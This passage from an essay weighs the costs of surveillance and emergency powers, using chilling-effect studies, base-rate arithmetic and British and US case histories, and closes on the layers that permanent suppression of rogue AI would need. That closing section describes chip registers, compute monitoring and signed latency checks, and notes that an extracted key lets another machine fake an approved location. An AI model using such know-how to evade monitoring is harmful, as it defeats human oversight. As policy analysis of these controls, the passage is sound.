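- Intrusion is the loss of privacy when officials go through someone's messages, home or movements. Agencies can count searches and targets, but not how much each search matters to the person.
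- A chilling effect is people giving up lawful speech, reading or association because they may be watched. Researchers can estimate it from changes in behaviour and from experiments.
- Wrongful suspicion is what happens to innocent people whom a system picks out. Anyone who knows the system's error rates can calculate how many there will be.
- Unequal burdens arise when one group bears most of the other costs. Outsiders can measure them if the agency records whom it stops or investigates.
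- Capacity for abuse is the data and equipment that a later government could turn on its critics. Nobody can measure this in advance, because it depends on who governs next.

Even counting intrusions is difficult. Eddington (2026) notes in a Cato Institute commentary, *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, that the US government has refused for nine years to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects under Section 702. The FBI did report up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' data in 2021. More than half were made in hacking investigations to look for possible victims. The total counts these the same as searches for a protester's messages, which most people would probably mind more.

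Intrusion is a separate cost from chilling. If an analyst secretly reads someone's email, that person loses some privacy but has no reason to behave differently.

### Chilling effects after the Snowden leaks

American courts have mostly treated chilling effects as speculative. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people couldn't sue over the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity merely because it made them afraid to speak. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it dismissed a challenge to Section 702 on similar grounds. Chilling effects are hard to prove because a researcher has to work out what people would have said or read if they hadn't felt watched.

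Edward Snowden's leaks made this easier, because people around the world learned about the NSA's surveillance at the same time, in June 2013. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared traffic before and after the leaks to 48 English Wikipedia articles matching terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles included "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but also "Nigeria" and "nationalism". They drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

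Penney fitted the monthly totals to this equation:

views = *a* + *b* × (months since the start) + *c* × (0 before the leaks, 1 after) + *d* × (months since the leaks)

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the monthly growth before the leaks. A chilling effect would make *c* negative, meaning a sudden fall in June 2013. A lasting effect might also make *d* negative, meaning slower growth afterwards.

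Penney estimated a sudden fall of 995,085 views, over 30 per cent of the total for May 2013. But views of the article on Hamas had risen sharply during fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the fall was 693,617 views, or just under 25 per cent. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

Some of this fall had nothing to do with terrorism, since traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent in the same month. That leaves roughly 10 percentage points for fear of surveillance to explain. Penney also compared articles that should worry readers less. Views of 34 articles on infrastructure fell by only 2 per cent. Views of 23 articles on domestic security fell by 19 per cent at first, but the fall was no longer statistically significant once Penney corrected for the similarity between one month's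 traffic and the next. After the same correction, views of the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles still fell by 25 per cent.

This is good evidence that readers turned away from terrorism articles in particular, but weaker evidence that surveillance was the only reason. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent extra readers to articles on terrorism and homemade bombs, so traffic might have dropped by June anyway. The change in trend is significant only when the Hamas article is left out. Penney also acknowledges that the data don't show where readers lived or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

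*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) examines Google searches for 282 terms during 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. The terms came from a Homeland Security list, Google's list of popular searches and a list of embarrassing topics. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend. After the Snowden leaks, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent. Searches for personally sensitive terms also fell, but mainly outside the United States, so Americans seem to have worried about the government rather than about privacy in general.

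Google publishes a relative index, not the number of searches, so nobody can tell how many searches people gave up. The effect may also have been brief. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* cites earlier work on Google searches that found a 5 per cent fall, and reports that searches returned to normal after a few months. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), on the statistics blog StatsChat, calls the American change "small but definite" and the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

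Surveys that ask people whether surveillance has changed their behaviour disagree. Eddington cites a 2013 survey of more than 520 American writers by the free-speech group PEN America, in which one in six had avoided writing or speaking about a topic for fear of surveillance. But in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, Keller cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 89.1 per cent reported no change in their behaviour online. Muslims had more reason than most Americans to expect surveillance, so this result counts against the idea that surveillance silences people on a large scale. Writers who were already worried may have been more likely to answer PEN's survey, and some Muslims may not have wanted to tell a stranger that they had changed their habits.

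### Newer experiments

An experiment can separate the effect of being reminded of surveillance from the effects of other events, because the researcher decides at random who is reminded. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. Every three days, each participant read a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, and 70 per cent of the time both mentioned data tracking. For one topic, some participants read about abortion bans in American states, while others read about women deleting period-tracking apps because of such bans.

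When the material mentioned tracking, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable fell by 13 per cent for searching for information and by 23 per cent for giving a personal detail. But participants who saw more of this material over the six weeks weren't consistently more guarded overall than those who saw less, which suggests the reaction was brief.

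The articles raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, much less than they lowered comfort with sharing opinions, so part of the drop in comfort may have come from other differences between the articles. But everyone in the study already lived with data tracking, so the experiment could measure only the effect of an extra reminder. In follow-up discussions, some participants thought they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university running it.

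Speaking openly was riskier in Kazakhstan, where the authorities had arrested thousands of people after mass protests in January 2022. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people there in November 2023. Before the political questions, some read that the government could access information about what people did online, some read that encryption protected their answers, and the rest read only standard instructions. The surveillance reminder raised the share who preferred not to answer by an average of 3.3 percentage points, mainly because of a question on whether protest was justified. The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among those who didn't. The promise of encryption made no measurable difference, so reassurance may not easily undo a chilling effect.

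Other recent studies have found no effect. According to a review by Festic and colleagues, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) found that teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not make them more guarded. Mak, Koo and Rojas (2024) surveyed 504 people and found that Hong Kong's national security law had no direct effect on their political expression on Facebook.

The best estimate is therefore that the average effect is real but small, may fade, and is probably larger for people with more to fear. Even a small effect could mean a lot of lost speech across a whole country. But this evidence is little help to someone trying to sue, because an average fall in traffic doesn't prove that surveillance silenced a particular person. The US government hasn't tried to measure the effect. Eddington reports that when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asked about Section 702, officials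 answered that they had "no reliable way" to do so.

### Wrongful suspicion and the base rate

When an agency searches a large population for something very rare, even an accurate test will flag mostly innocent people. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the result depends on how common the thing is in that population.

Suppose 3,000 terrorists live in a country of 300 million people, and a screening system flags 99 per cent of the terrorists and 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

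1. The system flags 99 per cent of 3,000 terrorists, which is 2,970 people.
2. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 299,997,000 people, which is about 300,000.
3. Terrorists make up 2,970 of roughly 303,000 flagged people, or about 1 per cent.

The system is wrong about only one innocent person in a thousand, yet about 99 out of every 100 people it flags are innocent.

The same arithmetic would apply to a search for rogue AI. Suppose 100 of 100 million cloud accounts are hosting it, and compute monitoring has the same error rates. The monitoring would flag 99 of those 100 accounts and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

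A second check on the flagged cases helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates and that investigators act only when both flag the same person or account.

| | Terrorists among 300 million people | Rogue AI among 100 million cloud accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 3,000 | 100 |
| Hits after one check | 2,970 | 99 |
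| False alarms after one check | about 300,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hits after two checks | 2,940 | 98 |
| False alarms after two checks | about 300 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 50% |

The ratio of hits to false alarms equals the ratio of real cases to innocent ones, multiplied by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With these figures, each independent check multiplies the ratio by 990.

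It is hard to make a second check independent of the first. If the first flags people for phoning a suspect's number, a second based on the same phone records will probably repeat many of its mistakes. If half of the 300,000 innocent people also failed the second check, about 150,000 false alarms would remain, and only 2 per cent of the flags would be right. A cloud customer who legitimately runs thousands of AI agents might fail any check based on computer use, but could resolve the matter by explaining what the agents were for.

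The extra check also raises the number of real cases missed, from 30 terrorists to 60 and from one host of rogue AI to two. A missed host could be the more serious mistake, because the AI could spread from it again.

Agencies can reply that they rarely screen a whole population and usually start from a tip or a known contact, which greatly reduces false alarms. If investigators can narrow the search to 30,000 people of whom 300 are terrorists, a single check with the same error rates correctly flags 297 of the terrorists and wrongly flags about 30 other people. But the error rates in these examples are generous. Known terrorists are so few and so varied that it would be hard to confirm that a test catches 99 per cent of them.

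The harm also depends on what follows a false alarm. An analyst may glance at a file and close it, or an innocent person may be unable to board a plane. A cloud account inspection is less frightening than a police interview, but the inspector may see private data, and shutting down the wrong account could cut off a hospital's access to its records.

### Burdens on particular groups

After 2001 the New York Police Department set up the Demographics Unit, which sent plain-clothes officers to record where Muslims ate, shopped and prayed. It listed 28 "ancestries of interest", nearly all of them linked to countries with large Muslim populations. The Associated Press revealed the programme in 2011. The following year Thomas Galati, who commanded the department's intelligence division, testified that the unit's work had not led to any terrorism investigations in his six years there. The department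 closed the unit in 2014.

In 2016 the department's inspector general reviewed intelligence investigations that had ended between 2010 and 2015. More than 95 per cent involved Muslims or political activity associated with Islam, though Muslims were less than a tenth of the city's population. This doesn't prove bias by itself, because Islamist terrorists were behind most of the known plots against the city, and the inspector general found that the police had valid grounds for opening the cases. But more than half of the investigations had continued after their authorisation ran out. The Demographics Unit is harder to defend, because it watched people who weren't suspected of anything.

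Muslims in New Jersey sued over the surveillance. In 2014 a federal judge dismissed the case, ruling in part that any harm came from the press reports and not from the police. An appeals court revived it the next year, and the city settled in 2018.

Surveillance can also affect people the police never watch. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, found that people hold back when someone else in their social network is the target.

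Low base rates give an agency a reason to screen only one group. Suppose that all 3,000 terrorists in the earlier example belonged to a minority of 3 million people. Screening only that minority would give the same 2,970 hits and about 3,000 false alarms, so about half of the flags would be right. Members of the minority would suffer as many false alarms as if the agency screened everyone, but the other 297 million people would suffer none and so have much less reason to demand a better test. In practice, some terrorists would belong to other groups, and the agency would miss them.

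### What a later government inherits

A system that honest officials run carefully can still be dangerous if their successors are less scrupulous. In 1942 the US Census Bureau used answers from the 1940 census, which people had given under a promise of confidentiality, to show the Army where Japanese Americans lived. This helped the Army remove them to camps.

The labour that surveillance required used to limit what an abusive government could do with it. Even East Germany, with its huge network of informants, kept files on only a little more than a third of its people, as Tucker notes in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*. Software has weakened this limit. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Penney argue that AI can now read people's communications and answer detailed questions about their activities,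 which once took human analysts. They offer no new data on how far governments already do this.

Some critics think the danger has already arrived in the United States. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) warned that Trump loyalists now ran the main law enforcement and intelligence agencies while the administration was going after its critics. Its firmest evidence concerned a narrower group, applicants for visas and green cards. The Department of Homeland Security had confirmed that it was using digital tools to scan their social media posts.

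Nobody can reliably estimate the risk that an abusive government will inherit a surveillance power, but the risk grows the longer the power lasts. If the chance of such a government taking office were 1 per cent a year, the chance of it happening at least once would be about 4 per cent over four years and about 40 per cent over fifty. A power that looks safe for a few years may therefore be too risky to make permanent. Auditors can at least record what data an agency holds, how long it keeps them and what would stop a new director from using them differently.

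### Do liberty and security trade off?

People often describe these costs as necessary for security. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend that view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that people value both liberty and security, and that a competent government will already have adopted any measure that increases one without reducing the other. Any further gain in one therefore reduces the other. In their view, the best balance shifts towards security when a threat grows. They also argue that judges should defer to the government in an emergency, because it has better information and can act faster.

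Searching every passenger involves a trade-off, because the government will find some weapons it would otherwise miss, but passengers will lose some privacy.

The argument is weak where it assumes that governments have already made every change that would increase liberty or security without reducing the other. The Demographics Unit reduced Muslims' privacy for years without producing a terrorism case, so closing it probably gave them more liberty without making anyone less safe. Dragu's model, in which agencies prefer less privacy even when that reduces safety, suggests that privacy may often be lost without any gain in security. Posner and Vermeule can answer that every government makes mistakes and that judges, who know less about terrorism, would make more. That answer addresses who should decide, but it doesn't show that a particular loss of liberty improved security.

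In "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that rights exist partly to protect people when violating their rights would benefit everyone else, so a greater danger isn't automatically a reason to reduce those rights. He also points out that weakening legal limits on the state may make people less secure, because the state can hurt them too. And he wants evidence that a measure will reduce the danger, since people may support it just because they want to see something done.

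His best-known objection is that a minority may give up most of the liberty while the majority gets most of the security. Talk of balance obscures this by suggesting that each person gives up some liberty and gets some security in return. New York's Muslims were as exposed to a bomb on the subway as anyone else, but only they had officers recording where they prayed. Adding up the gains and losses of the whole city would hide this unequal burden.

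In *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties* (McCabe, 2022), the philosopher David McCabe wonders how much his own concern about terrorism reflects the fact that he is much more likely to be on a plane than on the streets of a high-crime part of Chicago. Money and police time spent on counterterrorism aren't available for fighting street crime.

A defender of trade-offs can accept all this and count the costs to each group separately, or give extra weight to those who bear the most. A government could also compensate people it wrongly stops. Posner and Vermeule doubt that governments exploit minorities more in emergencies than at other times. But weighing costs in these ways would require figures for all five, and so far there are rough figures only for wrongful suspicion and chilling effects. Mueller and Stewart's estimate of how many attacks would justify the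 extra US spending counted only money, and including any cost to liberty would raise that number.

The strongest reply to Waldron is that security has to come first because nobody can enjoy other rights without being safe. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, takes this argument seriously, drawing on the philosopher Henry Shue's work on rights that people need in order to enjoy any others. A person who risks being killed for speaking doesn't have much freedom of speech, and neither does someone who risks being locked up for it. The argument therefore supports protection from the police as well as from terrorists.

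In the first weeks after an attack, the government knows more than judges and legislators do, and a mistake about liberty may be easy to reverse once the danger passes. But if the government plans only to suppress the threat rather than end it, the danger may never pass. After several years, judges and legislators have also had time to study the evidence themselves, unless the government keeps it secret.

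## Do emergency powers only grow?

The harms of a surveillance power add up for as long as it lasts, so it matters whether governments ever give such powers up. The libertarian economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known pessimistic answer in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew during two world wars and the Great Depression. He argued that each crisis left the government permanently more powerful than it would otherwise have become. His argument became known as the ratchet thesis, after the toothed wheel that can turn only one way.

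### How the ratchet is supposed to work

Higgs divided a crisis into five stages, in a passage that Lanke (2014) quotes on a personal blog. Before the crisis, government grows at its normal rate. It then expands suddenly, stays large while the crisis lasts, and shrinks when the crisis ends. In the fifth stage normal growth resumes, but from a higher starting point.

Higgs compared a government's power after a crisis with what it would have been without the crisis, not with what it was before. Suppose an index of government power stands at 100 and would grow by 2 per cent a year without a crisis, reaching about 122 after ten years. If a crisis pushes the index to 200 and it has fallen to 140 by then, the retreat is incomplete. If it has fallen to 115, there has been no ratchet, even though the government is more powerful than before the crisis.

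Higgs was more interested in what a government can order people to do than in how much it spends. Conscription, for example, gives a government a new kind of authority, whereas hiring more soldiers at market wages only makes it bigger. Higgs thought governments favour such commands in a crisis partly because taxpayers notice higher taxes more easily than other burdens. Surveillance has the same appeal because most people never find out whether an agency holds their records.

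One common explanation for why emergency powers only partly recede is that officials and the groups they serve defend what they have gained. Higgs accepted this but thought it couldn't explain why courts and voters also came to accept wider powers, so he also pointed to a change in beliefs. People who live through wartime controls see that elections still take place and newspapers remain in private hands. They stop believing the direst warnings about government control, and some of them benefit from it. As a result, the public will tolerate more control when the next crisis begins.

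*The Patriot Act as Swan* (Blackman, 2011) quotes legal scholar Laura Donohue's *The Cost of Counterterrorism*, which describes a similar pattern after terrorist attacks. The government assumes that it failed to stop the attack because it lacked powers. Legislators, afraid of looking soft on terrorism, quickly pass new powers and attach sunset clauses to make the most extreme ones easier to accept.

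"Ratchet" can refer to a strong claim, that power never falls back after a crisis, or to Higgs's weaker one, that it falls back only partly. A single genuine withdrawal disproves the strong claim. The weaker claim is much harder to test because it requires estimating what the government would have done without the crisis.

### Posner and Vermeule's objections

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, deny that emergency powers ratchet upward. They argue that supporters of the ratchet thesis offer no convincing mechanism by which powers could grow but not shrink. The thesis also seems to require people to keep agreeing to emergency measures without foreseeing that the measures will last.

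Posner and Vermeule also dispute the evidence that emergency powers only grow. Executive power has grown over the past century, but they think long-term changes in technology and population explain this better than a series of emergencies. They accuse supporters of the thesis of selecting cases that fit it and ignoring trends in the other direction, such as the growth of individual rights.

The objection about mechanism is too strong, at least for the United States. Because the president can veto a repeal, permanent powers are easier to create than to remove, regardless of what anyone believes. The British prime minister has no veto, and a new government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal what the last one passed. If this mechanism matters, emergency powers should shrink more readily after a change of government in Britain, and mainly when they have an expiry date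 in the United States.

In a later article, *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) point out that emergencies have also produced lasting improvements. The American Civil War led to the emancipation of slaves, and the Great Depression led to social security. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every lasting effect of a crisis is bad, but in making it they concede that crises have lasting effects, which is most of what Higgs claimed.

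Governments also don't get everything they ask for after an attack. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule 2008) examines three laws and finds that legislators cut back the government's request each time. In September 2001 the White House wanted authority to use force to pre-empt any future "terrorism or aggression", and Congress limited it to force against those responsible for 9/11 and anyone who harboured them. The first draft of the PATRIOT Act would have let the attorney general detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds, without court review. The final act allowed detention for seven days and gave detainees a right to go to court.

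These cases show that governments don't always get unlimited powers in a panic, but they don't test the ratchet thesis, which is about whether powers shrink again afterwards. Later presidents also applied the 2001 authorisation to groups well beyond those Congress had in mind.

### Britain's temporary terrorism law

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called its powers "draconian" and unprecedented in peacetime. The act banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA), let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers issue exclusion orders, which could bar even British citizens from living in Great Britain.

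Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 was due to expire after six months. Parliament renewed it, then replaced it with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, all still titled "Temporary Provisions". The Labour party voted against renewal for more than a decade in opposition. By the early 1990s police in Great Britain had detained about 7,000 people under these laws in connection with Northern Ireland and released most of them without charge.

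In 1995, when violence over Northern Ireland had declined, the government asked a senior judge, Lord Lloyd, whether Britain still needed special terrorism laws. Lloyd recommended a permanent law. Labour, by then in government, passed it as the Terrorism Act 2000, two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely settled the conflict. The act also covered domestic and religious terrorism unrelated to Ireland.

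This is strong evidence for Higgs's version of the thesis, because Parliament made most of the powers permanent after the danger that had justified them faded. But ministers revoked the last exclusion orders in 1997 and let the power to issue them lapse the next year. In 1998 Parliament also abolished the power to intern suspects without trial in Northern Ireland, which the government had not used since 1975. International terrorism was also a real concern by then, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, so Parliament might have wanted a general terrorism law even if the 1974 act had never existed.

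The limit on detention before charge is unusually easy to measure. The table shows the longest time that police could hold a terrorism suspect.

| In force from | Maximum | Who had to approve an extension |
|---|---|---|
| November 1974 | 7 days | Home secretary |
| February 2001 | 7 days | Judge |
| January 2004 | 14 days | Judge |
| July 2006 | 28 days | Judge |
| January 2011 | 14 days | Judge |

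The 28-day limit on detention without charge was a compromise. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked for 90 days, which the Commons rejected by 322 votes to 291. Parliament had to renew the limit every year, and in January 2011 a new government let it lapse. Police had not held anyone for more than 14 days since 2007.

The power therefore did shrink, which rules out the strong claim. But 14 days is still twice the limit that applied when the IRA was bombing London, and the limit for other serious crimes is four days. Crises may not have caused all of the difference. Police argued that they needed more time partly because suspects now had encrypted computers and contacts in several countries, the kind of technological explanation Posner and Vermeule favour. Suspects also gained a safeguard, since a judge rather than a minister now had to approve extensions.

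### Searches without suspicion

British police normally need reasonable grounds to search someone in the street. Parliament made an exception in 1994, after IRA bombings in London, and section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 made it permanent. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010) explains how it worked:

1. A senior officer authorised searches in all or part of a police area, for up to 28 days, if the officer considered them "expedient" for preventing terrorism.
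2. The home secretary had to confirm the authorisation within 48 hours, or it lapsed.
3. Any uniformed officer in the area could then stop people and search them for articles that terrorists might use, without suspecting them of anything.

The power was designed to last for 28 days at a time, and authorisations were secret. A court case revealed that the police had put one in place for the whole of London on the day the power took effect, in February 2001, and had replaced each one as it ran out, making the power continuous.

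In September 2003 Kevin Gillan was cycling to a protest outside an arms fair in east London when two officers stopped him for about 20 minutes. Pennie Quinton, a journalist there to film the protest, showed her press cards, but an officer searched her and told her to stop filming. The police found nothing incriminating on either of them. Gillan and Quinton sued and lost in every British court. In 2006 Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, listed eleven legal limits on the stop-and-search power, including the 28-day maximum, the minister's confirmation and yearly reports by an independent reviewer.

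In January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that these limits didn't work in practice. "Expedient" meant only "helpful", so nobody had to decide that the searches were necessary. As far as the judges could tell, no home secretary had ever refused or shortened an authorisation. The reviewer, Lord Carlile, could criticise the police but couldn't cancel anything. Because officers didn't need a reason to search, people who were searched could hardly prove misuse.

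The number of section 44 searches, which rose from 33,177 in 2004/5 to 117,278 in 2007/8, counted heavily against the government. Black and Asian people were searched disproportionately often. Carlile found in 2007 that some searches had led to arrests for other crimes but none had related to a terrorism offence, and that police were searching some white people just to balance the statistics. Arrest figures don't measure deterrence, so the government could argue that random searches discourage terrorists from carrying weapons. But Carlile saw little or no evidence that section 44 prevented attacks better than ordinary search powers, and by 2006 no Scottish force had used it.

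The court's Grand Chamber refused to hear the government's appeal, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Stop and search powers under review as European Court reject UK appeal* (2010). In July 2010 the new home secretary, Theresa May, stopped the police from using section 44 to search people without suspicion. Parliament later replaced section 44 with a narrower power. To authorise searches, a senior officer must now reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and consider the searches necessary to prevent it. An authorisation lasts no more than 14 days. Police in Great Britain first used this power in September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a London Underground train, and searched 128 people.

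This retreat was close to complete in its effect on people in the street, although the law still gives police a kind of power they did not have before 1994. Officers at ports and airports can also still stop and question travellers about terrorism without suspicion, under a power that goes back to the 1974 act.

### Control orders

Britain's most severe response to 9/11 was a 2001 law that let the government lock up foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it couldn't deport them. In December 2004 the House of Lords ruled eight to one that this violated human rights, partly because it treated foreigners differently from British suspects who were just as dangerous. British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament, but the detention power was due for renewal in March 2005 and the government let it expire.

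Control orders replaced it. The home secretary could make anyone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism obey a curfew, wear an electronic tag, accept limits on visitors and internet use, or move to another town. Each order lasted a year, with no limit on renewals. Control orders were milder than prison, but the restrictions now also applied to British citizens. The government used them on 52 men in about six years. Judges gradually limited the powers, ruling in 2007 that an 18-hour curfew went too far and in 2009 that suspects must know enough of the case against them to answer it.

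In 2011 Parliament replaced control orders with terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs), which had shorter curfews and a two-year limit. Ministers could no longer force people to move, and they needed a reasonable belief that someone had been involved in terrorism, a higher standard than suspicion.

After two men absconded, in 2012 and 2013, and Islamic State began to attract British recruits, Parliament restored forced relocation in 2015 but again raised the standard of proof. In 2021 it lowered the standard back to reasonable belief and extended the time limit on restrictions from two years to five. Since 2001, Britain has replaced indefinite imprisonment with restrictions at home, relaxed them, and tightened them again. The powers have moved in both directions, so "ratchet" describes them poorly, but Parliament has never gone back to relying only on criminal trials.

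### The American phone-records programme

The US government's largest retreat concerned a programme that most of Congress barely understood. In October 2001 the National Security Agency secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

In 2006 the programme's legal basis changed to Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The surveillance court accepted that all the records were relevant because the useful ones were somewhere among them. It renewed its orders about every 90 days.

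Analysts started from a phone number with a suspected link to terrorism and could follow its contacts for three "hops". They used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, but each could lead to the records of a great many people. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated in January 2014 that if every number has 75 new contacts, a search reaches 75 numbers after one hop, 5,625 after two and more than 420,000 after three.

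Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. The board reviewed the classified evidence and found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 didn't authorise the programme. Officials replied that the records were also useful for ruling out links to the United States after an attack abroad. The board accepted that this had some value but thought other tools could do the same job.

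The leak also made it possible to sue. Unlike the plaintiffs whose challenge to Section 702 failed in *Clapper*, the American Civil Liberties Union could show that the NSA had collected its records, because it was a customer of the Verizon business covered by the leaked order. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that bulk collection went beyond what Section 215 allowed.

Section 215 was due to expire less than a month later. It lapsed on 1 June, and the next day President Barack Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed it but banned bulk collection. The phone companies now kept the records. The NSA could ask for those connected with a particular number, up to two hops away, if the surveillance court approved.

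This was a real limit, but the agency still received a large number of records. In 2017 it received about 534 million call records from orders covering 40 targets, though the count included many duplicates. In June 2018 it announced that it was deleting all the records it had obtained since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. The problems continued, and the agency stopped using the programme early in 2019.

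The oversight board reported in February 2020 that the new version had cost about $100 million over four years and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of those reports gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The bureau opened an investigation because of one, and after the other it looked into someone and took no further action.

Even after shutting the programme down, the Trump administration asked Congress to make the authority for it permanent, in case it became useful later. This fits the pattern Higgs described. Congress didn't agree, but it didn't vote to end the power either. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and Section 215 expired in March 2020 without a final agreement. A narrower version from before 2001 came back into force, covering records from businesses such as hotels and car-rental firms. The FBI could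 still use the wider power in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

### What was present when powers shrank

The table compares the main withdrawals.

| Power | Evidence of low yield | Court ruling against it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 44 searches | No search related to a terrorism offence, as of 2007 | Yes | Narrower search power |
| Detention for 28 days | No use beyond 14 days after 2007 | No | Detention for 14 days |
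| Control orders | Disputed | Limits on how ministers used them | TPIMs |
| Bulk phone records | No concrete difference to any investigation of a threat to the United States | Yes | Records held by phone companies |
| Call records held by companies | Two reports with new information | No | Existing investigative tools |

Disclosure mattered most where officials had kept a power secret. Nobody outside the government could have challenged the phone-records programme effectively before the leak, and the London authorisations became public only because two people sued. But disclosure alone isn't enough, since Congress kept renewing Section 702 until 2026 even though Snowden had exposed it in the same month as the phone-records programme.

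Section 702 and the bulk phone records programme probably fared differently because one produced much more useful intelligence than the other. When the oversight board reviewed both in 2014, it credited Section 702 with real successes but found almost none for bulk phone records. Officials could therefore give up the phone records without risking much blame for a later attack. The low yield was probably close to essential in that case, although someone independent had to see the secret files to measure it.

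Courts helped limit emergency powers if they could hear a case and were willing to look at how officials used a power. In an older American example, the Supreme Court upheld rent control in Washington as an emergency measure in 1921. Three years later, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law resting on an emergency may stop being valid once the facts change. *Holmes on Emergencies* treats the two opinions as part of a single approach. Judges can apply Holmes's rule to a housing shortage by looking at rents and empty homes. The rule is much harder to apply to terrorism, because a quiet period is little proof that the threat has passed.

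A cheaper or milder substitute made retreat easier in nearly every case, because ministers could say they were still dealing with the threat. Such substitutes also explain why so many retreats were partial. The public learned of the clearest example only afterwards. In 2011 the NSA ended a separate programme that collected records of Americans' emails in bulk, after senators had asked for proof that it worked. The *New York Times* later reported, citing an inspector general's report, that the agency could meet some of the same needs with data it collected abroad and under Section 702, so analysts could still trace many of the same connections.

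The political route differed between the two countries, roughly as the veto explanation predicts. Section 44, control orders and 28-day detention all ended within about two years of Britain's change of government in May 2010. The incoming Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had both criticised Labour's record on civil liberties. In the United States, bulk phone collection continued after Obama took office in 2009, and Congress ended it only when an expiry date forced a vote. There are too few cases to separate these influences, especially since several were present at once.

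## What permanent suppression of rogue AI would require

Courts and legislators could cut back street searches and the collection of phone records because they could examine how agencies had used these powers. They can't yet do the same for a system that suppresses rogue AI, because no government has built one. But several of the likely parts already exist for other purposes. Cloud companies keep detailed billing records, banks report suspicious payments, and the FBI has deleted malicious software from thousands of private computers with a judge's permission.

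Permanent suppression would require identifying the machines a rogue AI could run on, detecting when one is running there, and removing it. The table lists the layers this would probably involve.

| Layer | What it could reveal about ordinary people | Who would run it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Who owns powerful chips and roughly where they are | Export-control agencies, chip makers | Early versions exist; compulsory checks proposed |
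| Identity checks on cloud customers | Names, company owners, reasons for renting computers | Cloud companies | Proposed |
| Reports on what chips are running | When and how heavily customers use their machines, and possibly their data | Cloud companies, inspectors | Billing records exist; tamper-proof meters don't |
| Monitoring of traffic and payments | Who connects to whom and who pays whom | Internet providers, banks, intelligence agencies | Exists for crime and hacking; proposed for AI |
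| Remote removal of software | Which machines are infected, and possibly what is on them | Police, with a court's approval | Exists for ordinary malware |
| Shutdown of data centres or networks | Little, but it cuts people off from services | Governments and network companies | Possible locally; speculative worldwide |
| AI systems that hunt other AI systems | Possibly anything on a machine they enter | Undecided | Speculative |

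### Finding the chips

A chip register records who owns each AI chip and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to keep such a register accurate. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, or the chips could report their own locations.

A server at a known place can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Checks from several servers narrow the area further. This reveals only a general location, so it intrudes less than a camera. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could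 make another machine answer from the approved place.

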